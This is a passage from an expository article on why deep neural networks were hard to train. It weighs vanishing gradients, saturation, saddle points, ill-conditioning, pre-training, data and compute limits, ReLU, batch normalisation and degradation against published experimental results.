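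An ordinary deep network has separate weights in each layer, so each layer could have its own step size. Bengio and colleagues tried the equivalent for recurrent networks, scaling each time step's contribution according to how sharply the error curved there. This beat plain backpropagation but still got worse as the sequences grew longer. Glorot and Bengio scaled the steps for individual weights in their tanh networks on Shapeset, which helped, though less than the new starting weights did. Exploding gradients are easier to handle. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) proposed capping them by scaling the whole gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold.

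Saturated units are harder to compensate for. A sigmoid unit with an output of 0.001 passes back about a thousandth of the gradient it receives. Steps a thousand times larger would make up for this, but they would be far too large for the unsaturated units in the same layer, and the saturated unit would overshoot once its slope recovered. A ReLU unit that is off for every training example has a gradient of exactly zero, so a gradient step of any size leaves its weights unchanged.

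### What shrinking gradients leave unexplained

The math behind shrinking error signals is correct, and it explains well why recurrent networks with long delays failed to train. It explains less about ordinary networks with three to five hidden layers, which are the ones researchers mostly gave up on. In a tanh network with five hidden layers and the old initial weights, error signals shrink by a factor of only about nine between the top hidden layer and the first, and the weight gradients start out equal across layers. Saturation is a better explanation for these networks, particularly those with sigmoid units, but Glorot and Bengio's account of how it arises is a hypothesis, and they wrote that many of their observations remained unexplained.

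The theory also doesn't clearly explain why convolutional networks trained well in the 1990s. Each of their units has fewer inputs, but this doesn't help, because the old rule makes n · Var(W) equal to 1/3 for any n. Sharing weights adds up the gradients from all positions in the image, which makes the total gradient larger but doesn't stop the error signals from shrinking as they pass back through the layers.

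Even when gradients no longer shrank, adding layers did not always lower the training error. Sussillo and Abbott trained networks with the right starting scale, in most experiments keeping the number of weights the same at every depth. Their 1,000-layer network made only about 50 mistakes on the MNIST training digits. Yet the lowest training error on MNIST came from a network of depth 2, and on a speech dataset from one of depth 16, with 32 essentially tied. Adding layers beyond that did not lower the training error on any task, and later work on residual networks found that extra layers can raise it even when the gradients keep a reasonable size. Sussillo and Abbott suspected that the cause in their deepest networks was the curvature of the error surface. The output of these networks may be so sensitive to the first layer's weights that steps along the gradient cannot reduce the error effectively.

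## Error surfaces with poor minima, saddle points and uneven slopes

Sussillo and Abbott's suspicion about curvature belongs to another group of explanations, which concern the shape of the training error as a function of the weights. The training error can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, so it can stop or become very slow even when there is much lower ground elsewhere.

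A network with two weights in a row shows most of what can go wrong. It computes y = w₁w₂x and has to output 1 when x is 1, so its error is

E = ½(1 − w₁w₂)².

A local minimum is a point from which no small change in the weights lowers the error. In this network, every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a local minimum, for example (1, 1), (2, ½) or (−1, −1). The error is zero at all of them, so it has no poor local minima, which are local minima where the error is well above its lowest value.

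At a saddle point, the slope is zero in every direction, but the error falls in some directions and rises in others. The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, where E is 0.5. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers E to 0.490, and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to 0.510. A plateau surrounds the saddle, where the error is high but the slopes are small. At (0.01, 0.01), each slope has a magnitude of about 0.01, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes each weight by only about 0.001.

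Ill-conditioning means that the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, differs greatly between directions. For example, if one input to a unit is ten times as large as the other, the error might be ½(100u² + v²), where u is the weight on the larger input and v is the weight on the smaller one. A step size above 0.02 makes u overshoot zero by more each time. A step size of 0.01 brings u to zero at once, but v shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes 459 steps to fall a hundredfold. The error surface is a long, narrow valley whose steep sides limit the step size, so progress along its gently sloping floor is slow.

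### Layer-wise pre-training

In the 2000s, researchers mainly suspected that poor minima made deep networks hard to train. Bengio wrote in 2009 that training from random weights got stuck in "apparent local minima or plateaus". He called the minima apparent because gradient descent had stopped there, but a stronger method might still have found much better weights.

Layer-wise pre-training, which Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced in 2006, seemed to avoid poor minima by giving gradient descent a better starting point. It trains the first layer alone on inputs without labels, freezes it, uses its outputs as the inputs for training the second layer, and repeats this for each later layer. Gradient descent with labels then adjusts all the layers together.

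In the original version, each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on at random with probabilities set by their weighted sums. The lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* give the usual training rule. The hidden units respond to a real input, the input units reconstruct it from the hidden units, and the hidden units respond to the reconstruction. The weight between an input unit and a hidden unit changes in proportion to how much more often the two are on together for real inputs than for reconstructions. If they are on together 60 per cent of the time for real inputs and 50 per cent for reconstructions, the weight rises by 0.1 times the step size.

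Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues took up layer-wise pre-training soon afterwards in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006). Their group also replaced the Boltzmann machines with auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and got similar results. Pre-training clearly lowered the test error, but researchers disagreed about why.

### Better fitting or better generalisation?

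One view was that pre-training helps gradient descent fit the training examples. The other was that it acts as a regulariser, which restricts a network so that it does better on new examples, even if it fits the training examples less well.

Bengio reported evidence that deep networks without pre-training can generalise poorly and can also fail to fit their training examples. Some reached zero classification error on their training examples, so fitting was not their problem. At equal training error, pre-trained networks had lower test errors. On datasets of fewer than a hundred thousand examples, pre-training often raised the training error while lowering the test error, as expected of a regulariser. But with a small top hidden layer, deep networks without pre-training did badly on the training examples too.

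Bengio argued that a large top hidden layer can fit the training examples even if the layers below it scramble the input. The training error is then low, but the network does poorly on new examples. With a small top layer, the network needs good lower layers to fit the training examples, and training from random initial weights did not produce them.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) argued in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that pre-training acts as an unusual kind of regularisation. A basin is the set of weights from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum. Early in training, the weights are small and a slight disturbance can move them from one basin to another. As they grow, the network becomes more nonlinear and moving between basins gets harder. Pre-training therefore determines which minima gradient descent can still reach, and favours those that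 capture regularities in the inputs. Its benefit depends on whether those regularities help to predict the labels.

An ordinary regulariser matters less as examples become plentiful, so Bengio described a test with a practically endless supply of them. A program shifted, turned and resized handwritten digits to produce 10 million images. One network with three hidden layers trained on all of them with labels. Another pre-trained on the first 2.5 million without labels, then trained on the other 7.5 million with labels. Error was measured on the next thousand images, which the network had not yet seen, so fitting and generalising were the same thing.

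The pre-trained network ended with a clearly lower error, although it was trained on fewer labels. Its advantage could not have come only from preventing it from memorising a limited set. Bengio concluded that pre-training finds better minima. He considered this compatible with regularisation, because a network stuck in one basin remains affected by its starting point however many examples follow. The test covered one network on one task, and its results could reflect either a poor minimum or a plateau that a better training method would have crossed.

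### Crossing narrow valleys

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, proposed that most apparent minima are places with "pathological curvature", where the only useful way down is along a gently sloping valley floor. Newton's method handles this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. In the valley ½(100u² + v²), it reaches the bottom in one step from any starting point.

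The Hessian, the full table of curvatures, has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights. Martens avoided computing it by using conjugate gradients, a standard procedure that needs only the Hessian's products with individual directions to find a good step. Each product can be found from the change in the gradient after a tiny move in that direction. He also adjusted how far to trust the curvature estimate as training went on.

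He tested the method on deep auto-encoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. The one for drawings of curves had 11 hidden layers, with only six units in the middle layer, and the one for handwritten digits had seven. The table gives the average squared error of the rebuilt images. The first row is for Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 approach, repeated with longer training.

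| Start and training method | Curves, training | Curves, test | Digits, training | Digits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, older method | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 2.72 |
| Random, Hessian-free | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| Pre-trained, Hessian-free | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 2.46 |

With the new method, pre-training hardly changed the training error but still lowered the test error on the digits. This goes a long way towards settling the dispute for these networks. Pre-training had helped weaker methods to fit the training data, and once fitting was easy, its remaining benefit was better generalisation. The 2015 slides also conclude that pre-training is unnecessary for optimisation but helps a lot when labels are scarce.

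Momentum takes much less computation and worked almost as well. It keeps a velocity equal to a fraction μ of the previous velocity plus the new gradient step. Where the gradients keep pointing the same way, the steps add up, reaching 100 times the basic step for μ = 0.99. Where the gradients keep reversing, as between the sides of a valley, the steps largely cancel. In theory, momentum reduces the number of steps needed near a minimum by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, which is ten in the example above.

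Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, trained the same auto-encoders from random weights, raising μ slowly during training. These are the training errors:

| Images | No momentum | Best momentum | Improved Hessian-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

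Researchers had known of momentum for decades, but theory predicted no advantage from it in the last stage of training, when the noise from training on a few examples at a time dominates. Sutskever and colleagues argued that deep networks spend most of their training in an earlier stage, when the slopes are still consistent.

### Saddle points instead of minima

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that poor local minima should be rare in any network with many weights. A point where all slopes are zero is a minimum only if the surface curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve upwards or downwards, all of 20 directions would curve upwards at about one in a million such points, and a network has far more than 20 directions.

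Physicists had worked out that, for random functions of many variables, the higher the error at a level point (where the slope is zero), the larger the share of directions that curve downwards. Level points with a high error are therefore almost always saddle points, and nearly all local minima have an error close to the lowest possible. The theory also predicts many nearly flat directions around the saddles, so gradient descent slows down there and seems to have reached a minimum.

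A neural network's error is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the theory for random functions still applied. They trained small networks on digits and photographs reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, then searched for points where the error surface was level, both near the training path and elsewhere. The share of downward directions at these points rose with the error, as predicted. The distribution of curvatures did not match the theory exactly, and the networks were tiny by later standards.

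Newton's method makes the problem of saddle points worse, because dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so it moves toward the saddle. On the surface 5x² − y², it jumps from any point straight to the saddle at (0, 0). Dauphin and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the curvature instead. Each step then still brings x to zero but doubles y. Starting from y = 0.001, this method passes y = 1 in ten steps, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes 38.

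On the digit auto-encoder, gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0. Switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier result, so the stall was clearly not at a minimum. It may not have been at a saddle point either, since the new method also speeds up progress along narrow valleys. Arjovsky (2015), in *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization*, still wrote that curvature-based methods were of limited use in deep learning because they need a lot of computation and tend to move toward saddle points.

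### The straight path from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles by measuring the training error at points along the straight line between a network's starting weights and its trained weights. For all seven networks they studied, which included sigmoid, ReLU, convolutional and recurrent ones, the error fell along a simple, nearly bowl-shaped curve or with only minor obstacles. The convolutional network had a low barrier near its starting weights. One generative network had a poor local minimum on the line, but its actual training path went around it.

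The two-weight network behaves the same way. On the line from near (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both weights equal t, the error is ½(1 − t²)², which is flat at first and then falls smoothly. The line between the solutions (−1, −1) and (1, 1) crosses the saddle at the origin, where E is 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues also found barriers between separately trained solutions of larger networks, and suggested that these solutions differ mainly in how training left the saddle at the origin.

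The straight line from the initial to the final weights is known only after training has ended, so a smooth fall in error along it does not make the solution easy to find. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested networks already known to train well, and acknowledged that other settings might be much harder. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found the same smooth fall on MNIST, but in larger modern networks the error stayed high along the line until close to the solution. On lines starting from weights a little way into training, a barrier of higher error appeared. These results remove the evidence that large networks face no complicated obstacles, though they do not show that poor minima make training hard.

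### The case that can be solved exactly

Saxe and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for deep networks without activation functions. Extra layers add nothing to what such a network can represent, so any slowness in training comes from depth alone. With one hidden layer, the error surface of such a network has saddle points but no poor local minima.

Its training data break up into independent patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs with some strength s. From suitable starting weights, the network learns every pattern separately, as if by its own two-weight network with error ½(s − ab)². If a and b start equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate

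du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t is training time. When u is tiny, so is its rate of change. As u grows it speeds up, and it slows down again near s.

When a pattern has strength s = 1 and the network's learned strength u starts at 0.000001, a two-layer network needs 5.8 units of time to bring u to 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. A single weight that learns the same pattern directly reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units. With two patterns of strengths 4 and 1, the two-layer network is halfway through learning the first at time 1.9 and halfway through the second at time 6.9. Its error therefore falls suddenly, stays almost constant, and falls suddenly again. The network learns strong patterns first. In data about living things, these tend to be the broad distinctions, as Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* shows with properties such as moving, having roots and flying.

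The solution also explains how pre-training speeds up learning on tasks that suit it. Pre-training leaves the strengths near 1 instead of near 0, so the network starts beyond the plateau.

Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a tanh network with one hidden layer, but warned that the match probably depends on the task. Theorists still build on the linear case. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) combines linear modules into a theory of how ReLU networks learn features, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived their formula for abstraction from linear networks. Dandi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar escape from tiny starting weights early in the training of nonlinear networks.

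### Where the predictions differ from those about gradient size

In a long chain of weights, the plateau and the vanishing gradient are the same thing. Suppose ten weights each start at 0.1 and their product should be 1. The slope for each weight is the product of the other nine, about 10⁻⁹. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent would take about 125 million steps to escape the saddle at the origin. With only two weights, also starting at 0.1, it would take about 26 steps to bring each weight to 0.8.

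The curvature shrinks along with the slope, so dividing the slope by the curvature restores a useful step. With Dauphin and colleagues' rule, each step raises the ten weights by about a ninth, so they reach 0.8 in about 20 steps. Martens argued similarly that small gradients matter in real networks because they are small relative to those near the output, and that a method that corrects for curvature should compensate.

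The explanations lead to different predictions once the starting weights have the right scale. If the size of the gradient were the only problem, plain gradient descent should then do well. In Sutskever and colleagues' experiments, its error on the curves task was more than six times that of the best momentum run from the same kind of start, which favours ill-conditioning as the explanation. Ill-conditioning is also consistent with Sussillo and Abbott's results, in which well-scaled networks stopped fitting better as they got deeper.

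A purely curvature-based account has its own failed prediction, since momentum should be able to rescue a badly scaled start. Sutskever and colleagues multiplied their starting weights by a constant and recorded the training error on the curves:

| Starting weights multiplied by | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 16 | 16 | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.35 |

"On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning" (2013) found that halving the starting weights ruined the result. It concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor starting weights, and that the best results required both good starting weights and momentum.

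If poor minima made deep networks hard to train, a better training method would not help from the same random starts. The auto-encoder experiments contradict this for networks that failed to fit their training examples. They are weaker evidence about Bengio's classifiers, which fitted their training examples perfectly but did badly on new ones.

Curvature may also help explain why convolutional networks trained well all along. Martens noted that two units with nearly identical weights create a direction in which both slope and curvature are close to zero, so gradient descent takes very long to make the units different. In his random initialization, each unit had only 15 non-zero incoming weights, which keeps units distinct without saturating them. Convolutional units also have few inputs, and Bengio had suspected that this made convolutional networks easier to train. Martens tried his initialization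 only on auto-encoders, so the connection to convolutional networks is a guess.

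## The view that data, computing power and settings were the real limits

Vanishing gradients and badly shaped error surfaces are faults of the training method. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation widely known in 1986, later argued that the method was mostly sound and that researchers had lacked the data, the computing power and the right settings. "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed", he wrote in his slides from January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. He listed four causes:

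- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers "initialized the weights in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong type of activation function.

In an earlier course lecture, *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues gave smaller factors, calling computers thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. They also blamed poor starting weights and networks that were too small, but did not mention the activation function. Part of the difference may arise because the lecture is about the 1990s and the slides are about 1986, when computers were slower. Hinton showed no calculation for any of these factors.

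### Plain backpropagation on a graphics processor

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether backpropagation fails in deep, fully connected networks or just needs more training time. They trained networks with two to nine hidden layers on the MNIST digits, without layer-wise pre-training or momentum. A graphics processor, a chip that does many simple calculations at once, ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, a program rotated, stretched and slanted them and added distortions that imitate unsteady hand muscles, so the networks rarely received the same image twice.

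| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 and 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 1,500 down to 500 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 2,000 down to 500 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 2,500 down to 500 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 1,000 each | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The network with five hidden layers misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent. The previous record, 0.39 per cent, came from a convolutional network with layer-wise pre-training. On an ordinary processor of 2010, the same training run would have taken about half a year. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, so the run would have taken more than ten years then. Their networks reached an error below 1 per cent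 in under two hours, but even that could have taken about two months on the older machines.

Their starting weights were also better than the old rule would have given. They drew the weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and used a stretched tanh, 1.7159 · tanh(0.6666z), whose slope at zero is 1.14. In the network with nine hidden layers, n · Var(W) times the squared slope is 1,000 × (0.05²/3) × 1.31, or about 1.09. This is close to the value of 1 required by Glorot and Bengio's condition, so the error signals kept nearly the same size as they passed back through the layers. With the old range of ±1/√n, they would have shrunk about 28-fold between the ninth hidden layer and the first. The experiment shows that plain backpropagation can train deep networks, but not that faster computers and more images would have been enough with the old starting weights.

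It is also unclear how much the extra layers contributed, because the first four networks got wider as they got deeper. The network with nine hidden layers had more weights than the one with four, but made slightly more errors.

### Replacing the activation function

Before 2010, ReLU appeared mostly in recurrent models of the brain. Nair and Hinton then used it in networks with layer-wise pre-training, and Glorot et al. tested in 2011 whether it could make pre-training unnecessary. They compared tanh and ReLU networks on four sets of images, including NISTP, which contains distorted handwritten characters, and NORB, which contains photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The networks had three hidden layers, except on NORB, where they had two.

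| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 81,920,000 | 233,172 |
| Tanh, no pre-training | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh, pre-training | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| ReLU, no pre-training | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| ReLU, pre-training | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Pre-training made almost no difference to the ReLU networks' test errors on the two larger datasets, and lowered them slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Glorot et al. also varied the number of labelled images from NORB. Pre-training on all the images helped the ReLU network a great deal when few had labels, but the advantage disappeared once every image had one. Pre-training also helped with restaurant reviews. The restaurant data had 10,000 reviews with star ratings and 300,000 without. A ReLU network with three hidden layers predicted the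 ratings with a typical error of 0.746 stars after pre-training, and no better than 0.833 without it. These results support Hinton's point about data, since pre-training on unlabelled examples could partly make up for missing labels.

Glorot et al. explained ReLU's success in terms of gradients. A unit that is on has slope 1, so the activation function does not weaken an error signal passing through it. They worried that units that are off might block too many signals, so they tried softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU that is never exactly flat. Without pre-training, softplus had a higher error than ReLU on all four datasets. Glorot et al. suggested that exact zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer are on.

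### The 2012 ImageNet contest

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) combined ReLU with large amounts of data and computing power. Their network had 60 million weights in five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained it for about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. They used no unsupervised pre-training, although they expected it to help.

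With five guesses allowed per photograph, the errors in 2012 were as follows.

| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs | 15.3% |
| Best rival entry | 26.2% |

The 15.3 per cent figure depends on extra data and on averaging several networks, but a single network beat the best rival by eight percentage points.

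ReLU mattered mainly because it saved time. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and with tanh, choosing the best step size for each. The network reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster with ReLU. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as those in their work using the older activation functions.

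Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to prevent overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and without these the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to make it much smaller. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they repeated Hinton's diagnosis, writing that deep networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

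Their starting weights, which had a standard deviation of 0.01, were not ideal by the later theory. Between the two layers of 4,096 units, n · Var(W) was about 0.41, so the variance of the error signal more than halved there even if every unit was on. The network still trained, helped by biases of 1 in several layers that gave the ReLUs positive inputs at the start, so at a depth of eight layers the starting weights evidently did not have to be exactly right.

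Depth contributed to the result. Removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong about two percentage points more often, although each convolutional layer holds at most 1 per cent of the weights. But the network was convolutional, and convolutional networks had trained well for decades. The contest is therefore strong evidence that convolutional networks had lacked data and computing power, and weaker evidence about why fully connected networks had failed.

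### Deep networks that trained before 2006

Two early successes used small datasets and slow computers, so they help to show what was needed. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, built networks one layer at a time without backpropagation. Each unit takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs a quadratic formula,

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃a² + c₄b² + c₅ab.

Each unit computes a quadratic function of two inputs, and ordinary least squares finds the six coefficients that bring its output closest to the right answer. The training method fits a unit to every pair of inputs, keeps the units that are most accurate on a separate set of examples, and uses their outputs as the inputs for the next layer. The degree of the polynomial therefore doubles with every layer. Training does not pass an error signal back through the layers, so it avoids the problem of vanishing error signals.

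Ivakhnenko's main example was a model of the British economy. With 14 inputs there are 91 pairs per layer, and the error was lowest at the sixth layer, where the polynomial has degree 64. This is poor evidence that depth helped. Ivakhnenko had ten data points for fitting and three for selecting units, and he measured the reported error of 2.7 per cent on the same three points he used to choose among 546 candidate units. For 1969, a year outside both sets, the model predicted 0.698 for an economic index whose actual value was 0.691. The smooth trend curve that Ivakhnenko had fitted beforehand gave 0.686, which was slightly closer.

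In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read digits from postcodes on American mail. The network had four hidden layers, two that detected features and two that averaged neighbouring values. Training on 9,840 images took about three days on a workstation, and the network misread 3.4 per cent of new images.

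Its first hidden layer has 2,304 units, and the input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. If every unit were connected to every pixel, the layer would have about 1.8 million weights. Each unit instead takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 26 weights including the bias, and the layer has 59,904 connections. The units form four groups, and all 576 units in a group share the same 26 weights. Training therefore has to find only 104 numbers for this layer, instead of about 1.8 million.

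Sparse connections save computing time by reducing the number of multiplications for each image. Weight sharing doesn't change the number of multiplications, but it leaves fewer weights to learn from the examples. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights, which gave it about four training images per weight. Without sharing, it would have had about ten weights per image. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many weights to do well on new digits.

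Hinton's diagnosis therefore explains why convolutional networks were an exception better than the theory of vanishing gradients does, because these networks needed less data and computing power. But this explanation mainly concerns performance on new examples. The network was also not very deep, with only two hidden layers that learned to detect features, so we can infer little from its success about whether error signals could have passed through many more layers.

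### Testing the diagnosis

Bad starting weights and the wrong activation function are part of the gradient explanation rather than alternatives to it. Hinton added the claim that data and computing power were also limits.

The settings also affect how much computing power a network needs, so computers were too slow partly because the networks had poor settings. The chain of ten weights takes about 125 million steps to leave its plateau if the weights start at 0.1, but only about 320 if they start at 0.5. In this example, better starting weights save as much time as a computer nearly 400,000 times faster.

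A shortage of labelled data cannot fully explain why deep networks were hard to train. Glorot and Bengio could generate unlimited images for their Shapeset task, yet their sigmoid networks with five hidden layers did little better than guessing. In Bengio's test with ten million distorted digits, the network without pre-training still ended with a higher error than the pre-trained one. Layer-wise pre-training also improved deep networks that had done poorly without it, using the same digits and the same computers.

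Shortages of data and computing power better explain why neural networks lost to rival methods in the 1990s than why deep networks did worse than shallow ones. Shallow networks of that period had the same examples and machines, so the shortages could have favoured them only if deeper networks needed more of both, as they might if they had more weights or learned more slowly. The lecture by Hinton and colleagues is about the failure of neural networks in general, since it concerns tasks where backpropagation "would eventually be a big win".

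This diagnosis also does not explain why much deeper networks were hard to train. In 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues had over a million labelled photographs, fast graphics processors, ReLU and well-scaled starting weights, but their plain networks still got worse when made deeper than about 20 layers.

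## What the successful repairs show about the cause

By 2015 researchers had found several ways to train much deeper networks. Each method also gives evidence about why such networks were hard to train. If a method only keeps gradients at a constant size, and the network then learns well, gradient size was probably the problem. But most methods change several things at once, and their inventors have sometimes been wrong about why they work.

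### Batch normalisation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed rescaling the values inside a network throughout training. For each unit, a normalisation layer takes the weighted sums for a training batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then multiplies each result by a number γ and adds another, β, before the activation function is applied. Training sets γ and β, so the network can undo the normalisation where that helps. After training, the layer uses a fixed average and standard deviation, so the answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

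This makes the scale of the starting weights almost irrelevant. If all the weights into a unit double, its sums double and so does their standard deviation, and the normalised values stay the same. By the reasoning behind Glorot and Bengio's rule, each layer then multiplies the variance of the error signal by roughly

(average of f′(z)²) / (variance of f(z)),

where z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a sigmoid this is about 0.045/0.043, or 1.03. With the old starting weights and no normalisation, each sigmoid layer cut the variance 48-fold.

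Ioffe and Szegedy added normalisation to Inception, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs.

| Version of Inception | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Normalisation, step size × 5, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Normalisation, step size × 30, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
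| As in the third row, with sigmoid units | never | 69.8% |

Normalisation alone made training about 2.3 times faster. Combining it with other changes, including removing dropout, made training more than 14 times faster. Without normalisation, a step size five times larger made the weights grow until the computer could no longer store them. The sigmoid version without normalisation never did better than random guessing among the 1,000 classes, which fits the explanations based on saturation and shrinking gradients.

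Ioffe and Szegedy argued instead that normalisation helps by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. When the lower layers change during training, the distribution of inputs to the layer above changes too, and that layer has to keep readjusting. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this claim in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after every normalisation layer, with an average and variance that changed at each step. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the unnormalised one. The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

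They also measured the shift directly by computing a layer's gradient, updating all the layers below it and computing the gradient again. If normalisation worked as Ioffe and Szegedy thought, it should have made the two gradients more alike, but it did not. In 25-layer networks without activation functions, the two gradients were nearly unrelated with normalisation and nearly identical without it. Together with the noise experiment, this is strong evidence against the original explanation.

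Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that normalisation makes the error surface smoother. They measured how much the gradient changed as they moved along its direction. Early in training, it changed nearly a hundred times less in the normalised network, so larger steps were safe. Other ways of rescaling the values smoothed the surface and sped up training by similar amounts. This supports the explanation based on uneven curvature, though smoothness may not explain the whole benefit. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes that part of it comes from letting gradient descent adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately, since weight normalisation, a related method, speeds up training in a similar way.

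### Degradation

Once normalisation and well-scaled starting weights let networks with tens of layers begin to learn, a new problem appeared, which He and colleagues called degradation. They trained plain networks, which have no residual connections, with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, and the 56-layer network had higher training and test error. With 110 layers, the error stayed above 60 per cent. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18 layers throughout training. Its top prediction was wrong for 28.54 per cent of new photographs, compared with 27.94 per cent for the 18-layer network.

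*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) gives training errors for simplified networks after a fixed amount of training. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the error from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual networks. The 44-layer plain network needed a step size ten times smaller than the others, which may explain some of its slower progress.

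Overfitting cannot explain degradation, because an overfitted network has low training error. A lack of capacity cannot explain it either, since the 34-layer network could copy the layers of the 18-layer one and use the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained for three times as many steps, and the deeper network still did worse.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because all their plain networks used batch normalisation, which keeps forward signals from dying out, and they checked that the backward error signals had healthy sizes. Some teaching material still blames vanishing gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, shows a plain 30-layer sigmoid network whose gradient in the first layer is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times that in the last. Vanishing gradients are a real problem for such a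 network, but the networks that degraded in 2015 had ReLU units and normalisation.

Growing gradients are harder to rule out. For ReLU, the formula for normalised layers gives 0.5/0.34, or about 1.47. The typical error signal would then grow by the square root of this, a factor of 1.21 per layer, at the start of training, or about 38,000 over 55 layers. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, cite a theoretical analysis by Yang and co-workers that also found exploding gradients in deep plain networks with batch normalisation. Kaiming He and colleagues gave no figures for their check, so it is unclear how their result fits with this analysis.

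### A direct path for the error signal

A partial solution already existed. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, described layers that output

T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x,

where H is an ordinary layer and T is a trained gate with values between 0 and 1. When the gate is at 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. Highway networks with hundreds of layers could learn by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the fuller account, traces the idea to long short-term memory networks. He and colleagues noted that highway networks had not become more accurate with more than 100 layers.

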